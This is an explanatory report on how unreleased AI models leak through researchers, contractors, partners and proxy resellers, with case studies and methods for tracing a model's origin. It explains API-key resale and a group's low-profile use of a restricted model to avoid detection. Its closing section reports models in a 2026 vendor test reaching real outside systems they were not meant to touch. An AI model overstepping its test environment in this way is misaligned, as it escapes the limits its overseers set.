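# How unreleased AI models leak through outside testers and partners, and how a model's origin is verified

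## Who uses an AI model before its release

A pre-release model is an AI model that has not been generally released and that outsiders may use only if its developer has selected them. Some of these outsiders look for dangerous behaviour, some try the model on real work, and some defend computer systems and want a head start on attackers. Occasionally, people the developer never selected obtain such a model or gain access to it. Other models appear in public under a code name, without naming the developer, and users try to work out who made them.

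In both situations, somebody has to trace an unfamiliar model to its maker. An attribution is a judgement, made with some degree of confidence, about who the maker is. Verification is stronger because it requires evidence that settles the origin, such as the developer's confirmation or a match with a known copy.

### Weights, tokens and logits

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly ordinary program that uses them. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has the file can run, copy and alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge. The developer saves the weights periodically during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Early testers may use a different checkpoint from the one later released to the public, so a tester's accurate description may not match the released model.

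Most outsiders use the model through an API, a connection that lets a program send requests to a model running on someone else's servers. They never have access to the weights. Whoever runs the servers can count, record or refuse requests, and can cut off a user's access.

A component called the tokeniser cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Model families often have their own tokenisers, so one family may cut a long word into two tokens where another cuts it into three.

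To choose the next token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The program then converts the logits to probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With only three possible tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a person who sees only probabilities can recover the differences between logits but not the logits themselves. Some APIs return probabilities for the most likely tokens and others return only text, which limits the tests an outsider can run.

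AI products with different names can share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this is true of Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit risky work, while only vetted organisations get Mythos. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks on which the safeguards intervened.

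### The outside parties

A red team is a group that looks for a model's dangerous or faulty behaviour before release. Developers have their own red teams and also hire outside ones. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that when Google was preparing the model for the public in autumn 2026, internal and external red teams tested its safeguards against misuse in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

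Government institutes focus on security. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because refusals would prevent testers from measuring what the model can do. An outside body may therefore be using the version that would do the most harm if it leaked.

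Evaluators from other parts of government may also take part in CAISI's work. By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Under an executive order, developers may also voluntarily give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property among the matters the order's protections must cover.

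Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for their capabilities and risk of misuse. In 2026, its access to models before release came to depend on the US government. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share models with AISI before release. It had dropped that request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story, via The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

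Independent evaluators, private organisations that measure models and often publish the results, may also need a model early. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that on the day Argon became generally available, Google announced that the model ranked first on the Vals Index, which compares models on finance, coding, legal and tax work. Someone had evidently run those tests before the public had the model.

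Early customers want to use the model rather than evaluate it. The bank JPMorganChase, for example, got an unreleased Anthropic model in April 2026 for defensive security work. Cloud and software partners, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, use the model on their own code and also run the platforms through which other customers reach it.

Academic collaborators bring problems that the developer's staff may lack the expertise to judge. According to Particle News, Google planned in 2025 to give selected mathematicians and academics the version of its Gemini Deep Think model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. More recently, Anthropic has let life scientists apply for access to biology capabilities that it withholds from the public.

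Developers pay contractors to write test questions, rate answers or run trials. Contractors are the least visible group of early users because no launch announcement lists them. They need working access to the model, often from their own offices and on their own machines. In 2026, people used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation through an outside vendor's systems.

### Glasswing and Argon

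Project Glasswing, the best documented of the restricted programmes, gave outside organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026 because it was concerned that the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four makers of devices, chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had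 already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the programme.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, so the term "pre-release" is not quite accurate.

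In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before gaining access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This brought the total to roughly 200 organisations within two months. A single organisation, such as a bank or a cloud company, may have many employees with a login. In October Anthropic moved the existing members into the top level of its wider Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams can apply.

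The commentary in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* questioned the stated motive for Glasswing. It compared Glasswing with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, and said the caution might be justified but still had "elements of a publicity stunt".

A launch limited to a few users can still produce a lot of information about a model. For example, Anthropic published a 244-page description of Mythos Preview's capabilities and safety tests.

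Google's restricted phase for Argon was much shorter. It began on 30 September 2026 with members of Google's Fairwind Program for trusted cyber defenders, according to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026). They and Google's internal teams were to get a version without the guardrails against hacking, while Google was still adjusting the public version's guardrails with feedback from early testers. Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Restricted access continued after that, since Google also said it was expanding Fairwind to hundreds of additional partners.

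### What the outsider actually holds

A developer is most exposed when it shares a model's weights, because it then has no technical means of seeing what the recipient does with them or of taking them back. Developers rarely describe sharing the weights of unreleased models, but some tests probably require it. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, and a test on a network sealed off from the developer presumably needs a copy of the model on that network.

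An API account exposes less than a copy of the model's weights. The weights stay on the server, and the developer can withdraw access, whereas it cannot recall copies it has handed out. Anthropic had to withdraw access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in 2026, when a US export control directive suspended all use of them. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

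An account is easy to share. A program can send thousands of requests through it, and the server may have no direct way to tell who sent them. The terms of Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* address this. Google checks the background of each applicant organisation. Partners must give each user a separate login with phishing-resistant authentication, restrict the cyber model to their internal security teams, and track employees' use. They may not share, redistribute or sell access. Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

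A hosted page or product restricts users further, because they can do only what it allows. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) offered its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model to governments and trusted partners only through CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws in code. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that there was no standalone API. An outsider who borrowed a partner's login could therefore use the model only for code repair.

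Some outsiders receive only a model's outputs and cannot query the model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, releasing a broad range of new results from an internal model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and statistics on how many problems were attempted. It estimated that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. It had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to publish the results. Mathematicians could check the proofs without access to the model, which OpenAI said it was still working to release.

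This order reflects how much control the developer gives up, not how dangerous each kind of access is. An API account for a strong model without guardrails may be more useful to an attacker than the weights of a weak one.

### What counts as a leak

A weight leak occurs when the model file reaches someone who isn't authorized to have it. For example, an engineer at a cloud company might have permission to run a model on the company's servers but not to keep a copy. If the engineer copies the file to a laptop at home, that is a weight leak, even though nobody new can use the model yet.

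In an access leak, unauthorised people use a model that stays on the developer's or a partner's servers. For example, a Fairwind partner might lend a login to an outside consultant who is repairing the partner's network. Even though the purpose is defensive and the consultant may be trustworthy, this is a leak because the access needs Google's permission and Google's terms prohibit it. Proxy resellers also leak access when they sell requests to a model through accounts the developer gave to someone else.

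An information leak reveals a model's name, price, scores or outputs without giving outsiders the model itself or the ability to use it. OpenAI's mathematics release made an unreleased model's outputs public, but this was not a leak because OpenAI chose to publish them. If a reviewer with an advance copy of the proofs had posted them a week earlier, that would have been an information leak.

In an anonymous trial, a developer deliberately tests a model in public under a code name. People often call such a model a stealth model. A model that appears without a named developer, as Ox Alpha did, could look the same to users whether the developer made it available or a partner did so without permission. Users may have to wait for a statement from the company to find out which happened.

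These four terms concern who obtains or uses a model. They do not cover a model acting on other systems outside its test environment, as in the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Why the record is patchy

Evidence about leaks and model origins comes from incident reports by developers and journalists, observations of anonymous models, controlled experiments in recognising models, mathematical tests on probabilities and weights, and the rules that govern access. The experiments and tests are the easiest to check because other researchers can repeat them. They show what a method can do under known conditions, but not how many leaks there have been.

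Finding out who had unauthorized access to an unreleased model depends on incident reports, which are usually partial. Anyone can download and examine a weight file that spreads in public, but an access leak leaves its main traces in server logs, which belong to the developer or its partner. Both companies have commercial reasons to say little, and the partner may also have promised confidentiality. People who got in without permission may keep quiet or exaggerate. A journalist who has spoken to one of them and received a short company statement often cannot establish how many others had access or for how long.

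Government involvement has added little to the public record. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The following month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had still not released the text. On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models. These reports may give officials a better count of leaks, but they will not necessarily be public.

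## Leaks by researchers, early customers and testers

Some leaks begin with people the developer trusted with access. In 2023 and early 2024, the weights of two language models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral, spread publicly after the companies shared them with selected outsiders. In November 2024, artists testing OpenAI's video generator opened it to everyone. In June 2026, several websites reported that somebody was reselling access to an unreleased Anthropic model. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the other cases because it comes mainly from social media posts and articles repeating them.

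### LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the 13-billion version takes up 26 gigabytes and GPT-3 would take up 350. A university group with one good workstation could therefore run a model that compared well with GPT-3.

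Anyone could download the program that ran LLaMA, but Meta restricted access to the weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply, and Meta decided case by case. Successful applicants agreed to a non-commercial licence and got a link to download a complete copy of the weights.

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted the LLaMA weights as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server for a company to shut down. The four models totalled about 235 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary portable drive. Somebody also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, supposedly to save bandwidth.

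A torrent link contains a hash, a short string calculated from the file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. Downloaders can use the hash to check that they have exactly what the poster shared, but they can't use it to check whether the poster got the file from Meta. That required comparing the file with an official copy, which did not depend on anything Meta said. Matthew Di Ferrante, one of several researchers who spoke to The Verge in March 2023, had compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and found that they matched.

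Meta did not deny the leak. It told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that its release strategy still struck the right balance between responsibility and openness. It also sent copyright takedown requests. In March, after one such request, GitHub removed llama-dl, a script by the developer Shawn Presser that downloaded the weights. Whether copyright protects a model's weights was unsettled at the time, since they are produced by a training program rather than written by a person. The requests could affect only websites that responded to them, and people who had the torrent could go on sharing it.

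Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI and computer security, predicted that the leak would lead to a great deal of personalised spam and phishing. Others welcomed the chance to study a strong model without asking a company for permission. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop, and hobbyists were soon modifying the models at home.

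Three months later, on 6 June, the two leaders of the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued that with so few protections in place, Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread widely. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks before release and what it had done since the leak.

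Their letter also compared LLaMA with ChatGPT, which refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money. LLaMA wrote the note. This is a fair complaint about LLaMA's lack of safeguards, but it has little to do with the leak, since an approved researcher would have got the same result.

Meta never publicly named the person who posted the files. Anyone could already get the original weights by the time Meta released a successor, Llama 2, in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

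### Miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face without saying who had made it. A link to the files also appeared on 4chan. The model was quantised, meaning somebody had rounded its weights so that each took up fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, the full model's 70 billion weights would occupy 140 gigabytes. The largest uploaded file used about five and a half bits per weight and took up a little under 50 gigabytes. Rounding makes a model slightly less accurate but lets people run it on much cheaper machines.

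Miqu performed surprisingly well. One user reported that only GPT-4 had scored higher on EQ-Bench, a test of how well models judge emotions in dialogue. People began to suspect that the file was Mistral Medium, Mistral's strongest model at the time, which the company offered only through an API. The name could be short for "Mistral quantised", and the instructions on the upload page were to use the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Both clues were weak evidence because a hoaxer could have supplied them.

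Comparing outputs gave better evidence. Users put the same questions to Miqu on their own computers and to Mistral Medium through the API, and posted pairs of answers that matched almost word for word. Models trained separately by different companies may give the same facts, but they rarely use the same wording for several sentences in a row.

Even a genuine copy would not have matched perfectly, because rounding a model's weights slightly shifts its logits. For example, if the program always picks the token with the highest logit and the top two are 7.31 and 7.28, lowering the first by 0.05 and leaving the second unchanged makes the model pick a different token. Everything it writes afterwards may then differ too. Small differences between Miqu and Mistral Medium were therefore no reason to reject the theory that Miqu was a copy.

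Miqu could also plausibly have been an imitation of Mistral Medium. It had the same internal dimensions as the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, which anyone could download. Somebody might have trained Llama 2 further on thousands of answers from Mistral Medium, producing a model that gave similar answers but contained none of Mistral's weights. The similar answers were therefore strong evidence that the two models were related, but weaker evidence that Miqu was a leak rather than an imitation. Comparing the weights directly would have settled the question, but only Mistral and its customers could have done that.

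Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers.

Mensch's post confirmed who had made the model and explained why it resembled Llama 2 internally. It also gave details that users could not have learned by questioning the model, including how it had leaked and how old it was. Mensch said that pretraining, the long first stage of training, had finished on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B (27 September 2023). The customer therefore had the finished model for at most about four months before the leak. How soon the employee leaked the file after getting it is unknown.

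Mensch described the file only as an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", without calling it Mistral Medium. The users were right that the file came from Mistral, but their claim that it was Mistral Medium remained a strong inference.

Mistral's response was mild. On the Hugging Face page, Mensch suggested that the uploader might consider giving attribution, but didn't ask for the files to be removed. Users had meanwhile converted the model back to a standard 16-bit format to train it further and merge it with other models. The conversion could not restore the precision lost to rounding, but it made the model much easier to modify.

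### Sora, November 2024

OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that makes video from written descriptions, in February 2024. The company gave early access to red-team members and a few hundred artists, including designers and film-makers. They used Sora on OpenAI's servers and never had copies of its weights.

On 26 November a group of these artists, calling itself PR Puppets, put a page on Hugging Face that let anybody use the model. Visitors typed a description and got back a clip of up to ten seconds. The page appears to have sent each request to OpenAI with credentials from the early-access programme, so OpenAI's servers made the video as if one of the artists had asked for it.

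The group explained itself in an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". The artists wrote that OpenAI had invited them as testers and creative partners, but was using them for unpaid testing and publicity. They objected in particular that OpenAI had to approve any Sora video before they could share it. They also said they weren't against using AI in art.

The page worked for about three hours. OpenAI then paused early access for everyone in the programme, including artists who had not joined the protest. A spokesperson said participation was voluntary and artists had no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. The company did not say outright that the page had been running Sora.

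Still, there was little doubt that the model was Sora. The people who built the page were in the programme, the videos carried OpenAI's visible watermark, and access stopped when OpenAI suspended it. Sora was much easier to identify than Miqu because the leakers wanted everyone to know which model they had opened. Users who looked at the page's code also found signs of a faster "turbo" version, and on 9 December OpenAI released a model called Sora Turbo to paying customers.

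### Claude Oceanus, June 2026

The reports about Oceanus began the day after Anthropic announced the June expansion of Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for Claude Mythos Preview. According to TestingCatalog (2026), a site that follows unreleased AI products, the identifier claude-oceanus-v1-p appeared on 3 June in the Claude Console, the website where developers manage their use of Anthropic's API. The earliest report that can be traced is *SCOOP*, a post on X from 4 June, in which leo (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to launch a better version of Mythos and had given a checkpoint called Oceanus to red-team members the day before.

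By 5 June, people on X were posting images and small 3D scenes that they attributed to the model. One person described his example as among the "first confirmed public outputs from Mythos" but did not say who had confirmed it. TestingCatalog reproduced several of these posts and cautioned that nobody had independently confirmed anything. An impressive 3D scene is poor evidence of which capable model made it, especially when nobody outside the company has a known sample from the unreleased model to compare it with.

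Cyber Security News (2026) made the more serious allegation that somebody resold API access to the model through a Chinese proxy service within hours of its reaching the red team. Anthropic then reportedly paused access for the wider group of testers while it investigated. The article names no source for either claim. It calls the seller an "unidentified actor", so it does not establish that a tester sold the access. It is also inconsistent about the timing. The opening says the distribution was compromised before the evaluation formally began, but a later paragraph says the resale happened after testers had the model.

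Other sites added little evidence of their own, so the five articles about Oceanus amount to far fewer than five independent sources. VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* relied on Cyber Security News and TestingCatalog, and noted that Anthropic had neither announced Oceanus nor confirmed any resale. The blog post *Anthropic Mythos / Oceanus Rumor* (2026), published on 8 June, listed the main claims as unconfirmed and gave 5 June as the rumoured start of testing, two days later than the earlier reports did.

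| Claim | Earliest traceable source | Did Anthropic confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier appeared in the Claude Console on 3 June | TestingCatalog, 5 June | No |
| Red-team members got a checkpoint called Oceanus on about 3 June | leo, 4 June | No, though it later confirmed that outsiders had tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 |
| Outputs from the model were public | Posts on X, collected by TestingCatalog, 5 June | No |
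| Somebody resold access through a Chinese proxy within hours | Cyber Security News, which names no source | No |
| Anthropic paused testing | Cyber Security News, which names no source | No |
| The resale price was $16 per million input tokens | Cyber Security News, which names no source | No |
| Anthropic would charge $16 for input and $80 for output | Community rumour, reported in *Anthropic Mythos / Oceanus Rumor*, 8 June | No; it launched at $10 and $50 |

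Cyber Security News reported $16 as the price a reseller was charging, but in the rumour that reached the blog, it was Anthropic's own future price. One of these accounts may be a garbled version of the other. The blog warned that a reseller's price, a partner's price and the final public price could all differ.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners, both at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The rumoured prices, $16 and $80, were both exactly 60% higher. That could be a reseller's mark-up, but someone could also have invented the prices. Anthropic had already charged five times as much for output as for input with Mythos Preview, at $25 and $125, and anyone inventing plausible prices would probably have kept that ratio. Cyber Security News described $16 as well above Anthropic's standard prices,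 though it was 36% below the input price of Mythos Preview.

The timing suggests that Oceanus may have been an early version of Mythos 5, which launched six days after the identifier reportedly appeared. TestingCatalog had noted that red-team access usually came a week or two before a wider release, and had guessed that the launch would fall in the second half of June. Anthropic's launch announcement does not mention Oceanus, a leak or a pause in testing.

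Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the two models' abilities and safety tests, confirms that Britain's AISI tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5. When quoting AISI's findings, Anthropic put the model's name in square brackets, which suggests that AISI had originally written a different name. That name doesn't appear in the quoted passages. Outside evaluators received different versions of the model, some with training against harmful answers and some without.

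The card also helps to narrow down who could have sold access. Gray Swan, a security company, was running a private competition for Anthropic in which verified participants tried to break Fable's safeguards. They worked inside Gray Swan's testing site without API access, so they had no key to sell. Several of the other outside security testers mostly worked on a variant of the older Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's. If somebody resold API access to the new model, the likelier sources are evaluators who had the model itself and business customers with early access. The payments company Stripe, for instance, had tried Fable 5 on its own code before launch.

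The claim about a pause is harder to check. AISI was still trying to break Fable's safeguards when Anthropic published the card, so outside testing had not stopped altogether by 9 June. AISI described its testing window as "compressed", which could have been the result of a pause of a few days or an ordinary rush to launch.

### How resale works

Reselling a tester's access takes very little technical skill. The tester has an API key, a secret string that identifies which account the developer's server should charge. A proxy reseller puts the key on its own server and gives customers a different address to send requests to. The reseller's server adds the tester's key to each request, forwards the request to the developer and passes the answer back, so all the customers' requests appear to the developer to come from the tester.

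At the rumoured Oceanus prices, a request with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost a customer 72 cents, with 32 cents for input and 40 cents for output. Ten thousand such requests would bring in $7,200, almost all of it profit if the developer was not charging the tester. The sudden rise in traffic might expose the tester, so a careful seller would have to limit sales or spread them over many accounts.

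A market for this kind of service already existed. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a network of proxy vendors that sell American models to developers in China, where those models are restricted or unavailable. It cites a report by the think tank ChinaTalk that customers could buy Claude tokens for as little as 10% of the usual price. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Cyber Security News.

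This makes the Oceanus story plausible but does not prove it. Resellers who normally compete on price could charge more for a model that nobody else offered, so they would also have a reason to advertise one falsely. VPNCentral warned that a proxy can substitute one model for another, and researchers have begun to audit whether resellers serve the models they advertise. Somebody who paid for Oceanus in June 2026 might have received an ordinary Claude model under a new label, which would be fraud rather than a leak.

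### Motives

Only the Sora artists publicly explained their own motives. They wanted to embarrass OpenAI, which required publicity. Mensch attributed the Miqu leak to enthusiasm, but he was describing another company's employee, and the explanation suited his own company, which wanted to keep its customers and play down the damage. It is reasonable to guess that the person who posted LLaMA wanted the model to be open, because they asked for no money and gave the files to everybody, but they may simply have enjoyed causing trouble. If the Oceanus resale happened, the obvious motive was money.

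A leaker's motive affects how quickly the developer is likely to find out. Protesters announce what they have done, and enthusiasts tend to share a model where other enthusiasts will see it. Resellers have to advertise to find customers, but they do better if the developer doesn't notice. Someone who wants a model only for private use has no reason to tell anyone.

### What a developer can undo

Meta and Mistral could not get their models back. Once thousands of people have a file, a takedown request removes only one copy. Anyone with the file can also change the model, for example by training away its refusals, and share the new version. A mark hidden in the weights may help a company find out which customer leaked them, but it doesn't stop the copies from working.

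An access leak ends when the server stops responding, which can happen quickly. On 12 June 2026, a US government directive forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after its launch. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI models, ran a script that sent the model a short greeting about once a minute. His API access ended between the request at 18:57:55 Pacific time, which succeeded, and the next one at 18:58:59, which failed. Anthropic was shutting down a public model, not responding to a leak, but a developer would use the same kind of control to cut off a stolen or resold key.

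OpenAI ended the Sora leak within about three hours by stopping the whole programme, which also cut off people who had followed the rules. Blocking a single account does less harm to other users, but it works only if the developer has found the right account and the person reselling access doesn't have another.

After a developer cuts off leaked access, people still have the videos, code and text they already obtained. If they have collected enough of the model's answers, they can use them to train another model, a practice called distillation. The new model gains some of the original's abilities. It is usually weaker, but the original's developer does not control its weights and cannot switch it off. A short access leak such as the one at OpenAI probably gave nobody enough material for this, but months of quiet resale might.

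### Leaks that nobody noticed

The LLaMA, Miqu and Sora leaks are known because someone made the models publicly available. A researcher who copied LLaMA's weights to a friend's computer in February 2023, or a bank employee who let a relative use a tester's account for an afternoon, would have left no public trace. The known cases therefore overrepresent conspicuous leaks.

In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission since its release and still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating the report. It is unclear whether the company had noticed anything before journalists asked.

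A government's theft of weights would probably attract even less notice, because the government would have good reason to keep the file to itself. Outsiders might never learn of it. In its system card, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think that such states were making this a priority.

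Incident reports are also a poor guide to how often leaks occur. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many people have had access to unreleased models, for how long and in what form, and developers seldom publish this. The number of people matters a great deal. If each person with access had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking a model, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, in a programme of 300 people, and more than 99% in a programme of 5,000. Nobody knows whether one in 1,000 is close to the true figure, which presumably differs between a volunteer artist, a bank employee and a government evaluator.

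The share of leaks that become public is equally uncertain. The three well-established cases here would imply about six leaks in all if half become public, or about sixty if one in twenty does.

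## Leaks through contractors and partners' systems

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, more than 50 organisations had permission to use Claude Mythos Preview. On the same day, a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord began using it without permission. They got in through a contractor, and as far as anyone has reported, no Glasswing partner gave them the model.

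### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access on 21 April, two weeks after the group got in. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces a longer extract of the report. The channel's members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites for details that developers have left unprotected.

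Bloomberg's source was also the member whose access mattered most. This person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software because they had done contract work evaluating the models for another company. Nobody has said publicly whether that permission was meant to cover Mythos Preview.

The group also had to find the model. A program that sends requests to a model must use the right address or name, and developers tend to name new models on the same pattern as old ones. A recent data breach at Mercor, a startup that does AI training work for several leading developers, had revealed the format Anthropic used for other models, and the members used it to make an educated guess.

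Bloomberg withheld the name of the contractor whose access the group used, citing security reasons, and Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* quotes the Financial Review as saying it was unclear which vendor was involved. The published evidence doesn't show that it was Mercor, only that Mercor lost data that later helped the group. Developers therefore face the risk that a breach at one supplier will help outsiders reach a model that the supplier may never have handled.

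The contractor's access was probably more important to the leak than the guessed address, although the headline of the Fortune story by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, attributed the leak to the guess. A server should refuse anyone without permission, even if they have the right address. Either the worker's account had permission for Mythos Preview, perhaps by mistake, or the system did not check permissions separately for each model. In the second case, other evaluators with similar accounts could also have reached the model.

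The evidence is fairly good for an anonymous account. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported it. A live demonstration is harder to fake than a screenshot, but a journalist watching a model build a web page still could not easily tell Mythos Preview from another strong Claude model. Anthropic did not deny the report, and its own statement referred to the same route.

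Two other claims seem to rest on the source's word alone. The first is that the group could use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models", which would make the leak considerably larger than the headlines suggested. The second is that members never gave Mythos Preview a cybersecurity task, and reportedly chose jobs such as building simple websites so that Anthropic would be less likely to notice them. Such requests could easily pass for an evaluator's normal work, so Anthropic could not rule out unauthorised users just because it found no alarming requests in its logs.

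Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. This statement is compatible with everything the group claimed, because people can use a model through a vendor's working account without breaking into the developer's network or disturbing other systems.

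Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. In late April, VKTR reported that the investigation was still open and that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off their access. It is therefore unclear how many people used the model and when they stopped.

Anthropic expanded the programme in June, six weeks after the first report of the leak. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), the new organisations worked in industries such as power, healthcare and communications, and Anthropic declined to name them. Outsiders therefore cannot work out which contractors might have access through them.

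David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is plausible, but a full count would also have to include contractors' employees, since this leak came through a contractor that evaluated models.

Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, since a random Discord group had done so. A state intelligence service has far more resources than hobbyists, but this group had a member with a working account. A foreign service would first have had to obtain one, and Lindner offered no direct evidence that any had.

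The headline of Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) was more embarrassing for Anthropic. CISA is the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and Anthropic had restricted the model so that defenders would get it first.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* drew a lesson about relying on vendor environments rather than technical controls to restrict a model. The two are not really alternatives, because a vendor's environment can have strict technical controls and contractors need some way to use a model in order to evaluate it.

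### One testing company, four developers

Some vendors work for several developers at once. One of them, Irregular, has offices in Israel and the United States and tests models' hacking abilities before release. Nobody is known to have leaked a model through Irregular, and the company found no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. However, a problem with its tests in 2026 shows in unusual detail how news of a fault at a shared vendor comes out.

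In May 2026, during Irregular's tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google gained access to real outside systems that they were not supposed to touch. The public learned about this in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 July | Anthropic notified Irregular after reviewing records of its own cybersecurity tests |
| 29 July | Irregular notified OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account |
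| 4 August | OpenAI published its account |
| By 7 August | Meta's involvement was public |
| 18 September | Bloomberg reported Google's involvement, which Google confirmed |

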